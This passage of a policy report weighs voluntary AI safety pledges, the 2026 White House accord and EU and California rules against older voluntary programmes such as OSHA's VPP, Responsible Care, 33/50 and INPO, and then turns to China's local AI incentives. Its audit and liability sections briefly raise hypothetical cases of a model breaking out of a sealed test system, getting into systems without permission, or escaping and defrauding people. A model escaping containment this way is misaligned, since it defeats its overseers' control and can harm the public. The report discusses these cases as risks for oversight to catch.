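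Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept a promise, if the promise is specific and the company publishes evidence. In the United States, a promise can carry some legal risk too, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers. A false claim to have run a particular safety test might count as deception, but a promise to "advance AI safety" would be much harder to prove false.

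Finally, a signal can be a warning that a law may follow. Suppose an outside audit costs a lab $5m a year, while a law would cost it $50m. If hiring an auditor cut the chance of the law by four percentage points, the lab would save only $2m on average, so it wouldn't hire one. But if six labs all hired auditors and together cut the chance by 24 points, each would spend $5m to save an average of $12m. Companies that fear a law therefore have a reason to make promises together. They also have a reason to choose steps that impress legislators, whether or not those steps reduce risk.

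### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to make eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

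The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Neither came with a system for monitoring whether the companies kept their promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to fill that gap. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

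The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other numbers.

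Some of these scores are probably too low. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A lab with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Others are too high. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no sound or image models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

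The study also can't show how much the companies did because of their promises. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, that group's high scores are partly a selection effect, since those companies would have done much of the work anyway. OpenAI, for example, had asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before signing.

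There is some evidence that the companies coordinated. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month they signed. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The association publishes technical reports, partly to help members keep their voluntary commitments. The six members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but they were also among the biggest developers of advanced models and had more safety work to report, so we can't credit the association with the whole gap.

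### What companies did after Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest part of the text, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the company's thresholds.

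It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Signatories were meant to publish theirs before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that month, so the deadline probably had some effect. By May, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, and the number was still 12 in December, which suggests that the others felt little pressure after the summit.

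AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one Chinese company, Zhipu, among the 16 original signatories. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined just before the Paris summit. None of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025. Neither had France's Mistral, Inflection AI in the United States, or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

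All three Chinese signatories therefore missed the target, as did five of the other 17. But three companies are too few to draw conclusions about Chinese labs in general, some of which have also made safety pledges in China.

The Seoul promise is more likely than the 2023 commitments to have changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so the summit can't be credited with those. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says the Seoul commitments drew on them. But nine of the other 17 signatories published frameworks afterwards. Some might have done so anyway, because customers and regulators were starting to ask about safety, though it seems unlikely that all nine would have.

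Many of the documents are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

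Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Without measurable limits, the strongest Seoul promise is almost impossible to enforce, even through bad publicity, because nobody can show that a company has exceeded them. Several companies also measured their models' risk relative to their competitors' models, so if one lab lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Some companies had weakened their frameworks since first publishing them and hadn't clearly explained why.

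These scores are harsh partly because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure what a company has written down, and its staff may do more or less than that. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often can't tell whether a lab follows its own framework, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

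### Testing agreements and a secret framework

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing information with the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed about 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

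The agreements are stronger than an ordinary pledge because government staff can examine the model instead of relying on the lab's description. But the number of assessments doesn't show whether any lab fixed or delayed a model because of them. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, which made outsiders less likely to find out. Tillipman says the testing continued.

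In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony for an earlier version of that order, Executive Order 14409, over concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object, partly because they feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days' access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final version cut this to about a month.

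Under the order, officials develop classified tests to determine which models are "covered", and the director of the National Security Agency decides for each model. A developer can ask for a decision before giving the government access, and helps choose the trusted partners that get the model next. These partners are meant to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids. The director can designate a model even if its developer hasn't asked, and the order gives the developer no right to see the assessment or challenge the result.

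OpenAI said within days that it would take part. Tillipman thinks companies agreed partly because they could help write the terms, and because a voluntary system is the best argument against a mandatory one. They also wanted government contracts.

Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework, and on 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but by keeping the whole framework secret, the administration gave up most of the benefits of a pledge. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab has broken a promise they haven't read, and a lab can't be sure that its rivals have made the same one. ARI's claim that the administration regularly prevents releases is also hard to check. Labs may still cooperate because they are afraid of annoying the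 government, but that kind of cooperation doesn't require a framework.

*Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) raises several practical problems with the order. Tess deBlanc-Knowles warned that a developer might rush a model to market instead of waiting, and that companies might not know whether to deal with CAISI or the new process. Raul Brens Jr. noted that the government took about two months to respond to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and questioned whether 30 days would be enough. Will LaRivee thought the order mostly formalised work that Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. If he is right, the order will add most at labs with weaker testing, but only if they volunteer.

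### The accord of September 2026

The companies had a large part in writing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted it, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. The accord states no penalty for not signing, or for signing and then doing nothing.

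Both sides had political reasons to make a deal. In a poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away. But Trump himself posed little threat of a law. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies had more to fear from state legislatures and a future Congress.

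The accord's four layers of control, from internal checks to a board committee, address some gaps. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit, and most frameworks didn't describe a senior executive responsible for risk. The board committee must also make sure someone fixes the problems the auditors find. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. Anthropic, for instance, had already committed to outside reviews, so the accord probably adds more at the other labs.

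OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord was signed, so the accord's promises can't have caused the halt. The same public pressure may have influenced both decisions.

Trump at first suggested that about ten people would watch over the agreement. In October he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of a task force (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. A company might reasonably worry about breaking a promise to these officials, who have influence over contracts and consumer-protection cases. But it doesn't know how they would respond, and they could treat two companies differently for the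 same failure.

According to Stan, the deadlines agreed on 3 December also require each company to announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls by the end of the year. The auditors are due by the same date, a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check. The extra month could be useful if a company lets its auditor comment on a draft.

Each company sets its own standards, so one lab might require its auditor to test whether a model can break out of a sealed computer system while another asks only for a review of paperwork, and both could announce that they had passed. Mascellino reported that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually solve this problem.

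None of the December deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they did to meet each commitment. If the reports also separated new work from old, they would help show whether a pledge had changed anything. For the accord, these reports would be due at the end of March 2027 and would cost the companies very little.

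### Europe's optional code and its binding law

The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act backs it with legal duties and fines. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria, and can then use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to prove that it meets them.

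Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere said in 2025 that they would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it, which makes a refusal much less dangerous to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Week in AI Governance* that the safety chapter considerably strengthened companies' existing commitments and gave regulators a way to enforce them.

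Mistral made both kinds of promise. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had still not published a framework 19 months later. In the meantime it agreed to the Code, which requires it to give a framework to a regulator, though the public may never see it. The threat of a fine seems to have influenced Mistral more than the risk of embarrassment did.

But signing the Code doesn't prove that a lab is careful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including Mistral and xAI, both of which had accepted the Code's safety chapter. The index is an advocacy group's assessment and covers more than the Code, so a company could fail it and still comply with European law.

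California has similarly turned companies' own promises into legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to make the framework vaguer, because a lab can't violate a promise it never made. The EU reduces this problem by setting criteria for what the framework must contain.

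### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a stronger reward for labs that volunteer. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit labs once a year. A lab could choose one of these organisations and apply for a certificate. If a customer misused a certified lab's model to hurt someone, the victim couldn't sue the lab for damages. The lab would still be liable for harm it caused itself, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. It would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

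The plan is based partly on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the labs the plan would cover.

Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with misuse. Judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would set the first standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. About half of the money awarded in such cases goes to legal fees and other costs. He compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks, whose owners aren't liable when a customer uses them to commit a crime.

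The comparison is only partly convincing. An electricity company can't tell whether a customer is using its power to plan a fraud, and it can't prevent that use without cutting off the customer's power. A lab can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can watch for suspicious ones, at least when it runs the model on its own computers. Ball himself lists this kind of monitoring among the safeguards that labs should adopt. A lab that could easily have stopped a crime seems more responsible for it than a phone company is.

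The value of legal protection depends on how likely labs are to lose in court. Suppose a lab faces a 2% chance each year of a $5bn judgment over misuse. Protection is then worth an average of $100m a year, and the lab should be willing to spend $20m on meeting a private body's standards. If courts rarely blame labs and the chance is only 0.2%, protection is worth $10m, less than the cost of meeting the standards, and the lab should not join. The scheme therefore attracts labs only when victims would give up valuable claims against them. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may have no money.

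Some experts want the opposite. Responding to the accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's harms would take "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between labs. He wasn't commenting on Ball's plan, but his argument counts against it. So does Brundage's case for combining several incentives, because a certified lab would no longer fear lawsuits over misuse. Its caution would depend almost entirely on whether the private body set good standards and was willing to withdraw a certificate.

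Labs might also choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke that body's licence, which would end the protection of every lab it had certified, so a careful lab would have a reason to avoid a lenient one. He calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission might well decide not to use it. If four of the five biggest labs had chosen the same body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one lab's failure.

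Ball also admits that the private bodies would be hard to keep independent, because many of the experts they need would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. He suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from industry. The accord lacks even these safeguards. A lab hires its own auditor, and no public body has to license that auditor.

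One of Ball's variations seems better suited to catastrophic risks. Full protection would apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500m of property damage. Above that limit, a court might presume that a certified lab had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the protection might disappear altogether. Labs would have less to fear from ordinary misuse but still have a strong reason to prevent a disaster.

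### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

The safety frameworks are the best evidence that pledges can make later laws easier to pass. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and a few rivals followed. The Seoul commitments spread the idea to more companies in 2024. A year later, the EU's Code and California's SB 53 both required frameworks. By then a dozen companies had written one, so it was hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. The US government's standards for its own cars helped regulators in the same way in the 1960s.

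The claim that pledges delay law is harder to test. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden ordered some developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Nobody revoked the pledges, so for most of that time they were the main federal policy on the subject. They may have made inaction easier to defend, but Congress also struggles to pass laws on many subjects where no company has promised anything.

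Voluntary pledges don't seem to have discouraged state legislatures from regulating AI. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI after the leading labs made their promises in Washington and Seoul. Illinois required outside audits two months before the labs promised them in the accord. The law may have led to that pledge, since a company that must hire an auditor for Illinois gives up little by promising the White House that it will have one.

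The two views are compatible, because a company can sign a pledge to put off a law and still produce something that legislators later use. Whether they can use it depends largely on how much the company publishes. The Seoul commitments produced a set of documents that anyone could compare and improve on, but the framework under the June 2026 order can't help most legislators or other governments while it remains secret. Whether the accord will help is still uncertain. Congress could combine the best parts of the standards due in January into a common minimum if the six companies publish them, but it will learn very little about what to require if they publish only the names of their auditors.

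## What earlier voluntary safety programmes achieved

AI pledges are too recent to judge by their long-term results, but some older voluntary programmes have decades of records. Four American programmes dealt with injuries at work, toxic chemicals and nuclear accidents. Supporters of all four could point to low or falling numbers, but it is much harder to tell how much harm the programmes themselves prevented.

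Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* sets out three comparisons for judging a programme's results. The easiest is with an earlier year. A stricter one is with what companies would have done without the programme, and the strictest is with what another policy, such as a law, would have achieved. Supporters tend to treat any improvement on the starting point as a success.

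### Workplaces with half the usual injuries

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, started the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. A worksite can join if it has a good safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days checking whether the site qualifies. Members no longer face routine inspections, though OSHA still investigates deaths and complaints.

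OSHA told Congress in 2012 that the average member's injury and illness rate was 52% below the average for its industry. A gap that large could arise just because safer workplaces are the ones that join. In an industry of equally large factories, half might have two injuries a year for every 100 workers and the other half six, for an average of four. If only the safer half can join, the members' rate will be 50% below average even if the programme prevents no injuries.

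If membership does prevent a tenth of injuries, the members' rate falls from 2 to 1.8, but the advertised gap grows only from 50% to 55%. The gap alone therefore makes it hard to tell a useful programme from a useless one. A better comparison is with the 30 safe factories that could have joined but didn't. Their rate is 2 either way, so the members' rate is the same as theirs if the programme does nothing and 0.2 lower if it works. Even this comparison could mislead if the factories that applied had keener managers and were already improving faster.

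Luck can also help a small site qualify. In the same industry, an average site with 50 workers would have six injuries over three years on average. If injuries happen at random, about 45% of such sites will have five or fewer and so beat the average. Their combined recorded rate will be 36% below average, although they are no safer than the rest. Luck can't explain a permanent gap because it won't last, but it makes new members look safer than they are.

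GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had paid for a survey of members, but only 34% completed it and nobody checked their answers. Officials told GAO they didn't need another evaluation because members' low injury rates were the best measure of success.

The reported injury rates were unreliable. One site reported no injuries for a period in which OSHA found a rate of 1.7 when it visited. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) compared OSHA's central figures with its inspection reports for 63 sites, which the auditors had not picked at random. The figures differed by at least half for 38 of those sites. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries.

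Sites could also stay in the programme after serious failures. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatal accidents. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that a site could have above-average injury rates for up to six years before it had to leave. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors and that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems. In 2013 it began suspending a site's status within ten days when a death led to an inspection.

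The deaths don't show that member workplaces were unusually dangerous. The programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008. At the national rate of about four deaths per 100,000 workers a year, even half that many workers would have had about 100 deaths over the same period. But safe workplaces were more likely to join, so this comparison doesn't show that the programme saved lives either.

A programme that only identified safe sites could still be useful, because inspectors could spend their time elsewhere. But GAO warned that running a growing programme was taking staff away from checking other workplaces. The same could happen under Arbel's proposed AI charter. Its members would also face lighter regulation, so a lab that became careless after joining could go unnoticed for longer.

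### A chemical industry code without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, so a company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper.

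Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, because they often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. A law required the plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They then measured how far each firm's plants were above or below normal, and how fast those plants were improving.

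Selection worked in the opposite direction in Responsible Care. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those with well-known names. Comparing members' and non-members' pollution levels would therefore have made the programme look harmful even if it had worked, so the important result is the rate of improvement.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that some firms used membership as cover. If a firm can point to the same code as its cleaner rivals, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart.

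The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others. Under the code, members were expected to help suppliers and customers improve, so non-members may have received some of its benefits. The study covered routine pollution but not accidents, although an accident was the main reason for the programme.

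By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited this research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Outside checks were a sensible response to the findings, but adding them is not evidence that members' pollution then fell faster.

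### Cutting toxic releases by half

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking chief executives by letter to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It called the programme 33/50 after its national targets of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, measured from 1988. About 1,300 companies joined, and each set its own target. The EPA offered publicity and certificates but had no penalty for companies that missed their targets or dropped out.

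EPA's *The 33/50 Program* says that releases nationwide fell by more than the 50% goal set for 1995, and reached that goal a year early. But EPA measured progress from three years before the programme began. GAO's *Toxic Substances* found in 1994 that 40% of the reductions so far had come before the programme started, and that companies outside it had made 26%. Depending on how much these two shares overlap, cuts by members after the start were between 34% and 60% of the total.

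Members would have made some of those cuts anyway. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) notes that an international treaty required companies to phase out two of the chemicals, which damaged the ozone layer, by 1996. Releases of these two, about 14% of the 1988 total, fell by 86%, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. The two treaty chemicals therefore account for about a quarter of the total reduction.

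The programme's effect is harder to separate from the threat of regulation. Congress had listed all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies expected binding standards later. Members and non-members both faced this threat, so comparing them removes most of its effect. But if companies thought that the failure of 33/50 would bring stricter rules for everyone, the programme may also have encouraged non-members to cut their releases, and the comparison would not measure that benefit.

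Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that members of the 33/50 programme cut their releases by 41.8% between 1991 and 1995, while other companies cut theirs by 30.4%. If the programme caused the whole gap, it would explain just over a quarter of members' cuts. But among the 368 publicly traded companies in their main sample, members cut releases by 42.4% and the others by 43.6%.

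The study's main test compared plants whose parent companies had all joined. Of these 2,034 plants, 126 had also made their own commitments to EPA. Two of the three main versions of the analysis found no significant effect from a plant's commitment, and the third found a reduction. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that the cuts had other causes. However, their design could easily miss an effect of the parent's promise, because a company could keep its promise by cutting releases at plants that had made no commitment.

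*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found instead that participating plants reduced releases significantly faster than others. It compared all eligible plants, whether or not the parent company had joined. Vidovic and Khanna tried a similar comparison with their own data and still found no benefit. A modest effect seems plausible, but it was probably much smaller than the headline figure of 50%.

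### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American company that ran a reactor, since a second accident might have turned the public against all of them. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential but shares the grades with chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly must face others who know that an accident there could hurt their own companies. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

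INPO's grades carry extra force because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine operators or close their plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. They also cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

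Pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the company running the plant for changes, and the company's top executives left.

Nuclear safety improved greatly after 1979. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Such a shutdown usually means that the safety system worked but something else went wrong. Reactors also became more reliable, producing less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s.

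No large American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The country's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk had stayed the same, a single meltdown would still have had a 10% chance of falling in the first 500 years. The fall in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence because shutdowns happened often enough to measure a change in their rate.

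It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare with. After the accident the NRC also demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. Companies had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Rees judged INPO highly successful, and the details of how it put pressure on weak plants make that believable, but a study of this one industry can't show how many shutdowns or accidents INPO prevented.

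The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

### Which features AI pledges share

| Programme | Entry standard | Inspection | What happened to poor performers | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Low injury rate and a good safety system | OSHA visits, every three to five years for top-tier sites | Some left, but many stayed for years | OSHA, with no routine inspections of members | No reliable estimate |
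| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Membership of the trade association | Self-assessment | No expulsions | EPA, outside the programme | Members cut pollution no faster |
| 33/50 | A promise to cut releases | None, but plants had to report emissions by law | No penalty | EPA ran the programme and had stricter rules on the way | Disputed, probably modest |
| INPO | Running a nuclear plant | Teams from INPO and other plants, about every two years | Pressure from other executives and higher premiums | The NRC, which could close a plant | Large improvement, with no comparison group |

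The largest measured improvement came in the nuclear power industry, which combined regular expert inspections, consequences for poor performers and a strong regulator. Inspections and a regulator were not enough by themselves, since the Voluntary Protection Programs had both. The important difference seems to be that a nuclear executive soon had to explain a bad grade to other chief executives and might pay more for insurance, while OSHA could leave a poor performer alone for years.

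Strict entry standards seem less important. INPO admitted every operator, including the worst, and then worked to improve them. Likewise, a demanding programme that includes every frontier AI lab would be better than an award for the two or three most careful.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't belong to the industry's association. These four cases fit that suggestion, but they can't prove it because only one programme succeeded. Nuclear companies also faced little competition, because many had guaranteed local customers. They could share safety lessons without helping a rival win those customers, which AI labs often can't do. A nuclear accident or breakdown stops a company's income, whereas a lab may lose more money by delaying a model than by releasing it with a flaw.

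The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 most closely resemble early Responsible Care, because labs chose their own limits and the pledges set no penalties. Under the 2026 accord each lab hires its own auditor, whereas INPO's teams grade every plant on the same scale, so executives can see whose plants are behind. CAISI's testing comes closer to inspection by an informed outsider, but CAISI can't close a lab or stop it from releasing a model.

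The EU's Code of Practice is more like the nuclear system, because a regulator backs it. None of the pledges has an equivalent of the nuclear insurer, though the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to make government suppliers carry AI insurance could help create one.

AI also lacks the data that made the best of these studies possible. Economists could evaluate Responsible Care and 33/50 only because a separate law made members and non-members report the same kinds of emissions. Voluntary programmes rarely provide such data themselves. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 didn't require companies to report the results of their monitoring. For AI, the closest equivalent to an unplanned reactor shutdown might be a model getting into a system without permission, even if it does no damage. To find out whether a pledge worked, a government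 would need every lab, including those that hadn't signed, to report such incidents in the same way, starting before the pledge took effect.

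## Central direction and local competition in China

China's central government sets priorities for AI, and provinces, cities and districts compete to carry them out. Local governments offer companies cheap computing power and cash for reaching official milestones, and sometimes apply rules less strictly. Most of these incentives reward building and using more AI. The main safety condition attached to them is that a model be registered with the national internet regulator, and the tests for registration focus much more on a chatbot's answers than on its dangerous abilities.

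### How a priority reaches a city

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to put the country at the forefront of AI by 2030. Provinces and big cities followed with their own plans. Cheng and Lim (2025) explain in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that local officials have personal reasons to join in, because their superiors judge them on measurable results such as growth, new technology and progress on national priorities. It is much harder for a mayor to show that an accident was prevented than to show that a robotics park was built.

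Local governments also compete for national status. By the end of 2021, 17 places had become national pilot zones for AI, a label that can bring extra money and more regulatory freedom. Guizhou, an inland province with a cool climate and steady hydropower, began developing cloud computing in 2011. Beijing made it a pilot zone for big data in 2014 and had included it in a national plan for data centres by 2021.

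Local policies that seem to work spread to other places. By early 2023, Chengdu was offering compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. After a meeting that December, the central planning agency recommended them in its guidance on data centres, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Ningbo among the cities that now offer them. China built up its solar, battery and electric-car industries in much the same way.

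The system spreads Beijing's current priorities, which change over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which leaders favour control or growth depending on how they see China's technology and economy. In principle, a safety practice could spread as quickly as the voucher did if officials' promotions depended on it.

### Investor, regulator and buyer

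Cheng and Lim think outsiders exaggerate how much Beijing commands AI companies. When the state invests, it usually takes a minority stake and has influence through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the business. The state also often listens to the companies it regulates. In 2022, for example, Baidu's head, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose policies that would speed up progress on self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

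Local governments can also reward a company by relaxing oversight. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to allow commercial driverless taxis, although no national law settled who would be liable for a crash. The city gave Baidu permits, enlarged the area where its cars could drive and promised to help the fleet grow. Baidu had more than 400 driverless taxis there by 2024, when one of them hit a pedestrian.

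We can't judge from a single collision whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. We would need the number of crashes per kilometre, which Wuhan's trial could supply. Testing a new technology in one city before writing national rules is a reasonable way to learn, but the officials who should stop a bad trial also get credit for hosting it.

Drone companies have received similar treatment. Meituan was delivering meals by drone in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved it. JD.com tested delivery drones across Shaanxi province in 2017, and the regulator made the province an official pilot the following year.

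Leniency may also go to well-connected companies instead of careful ones. Cheng and Lim cite a study of Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018, which found that the firms spent more on entertainment and donations when new local leaders took office.

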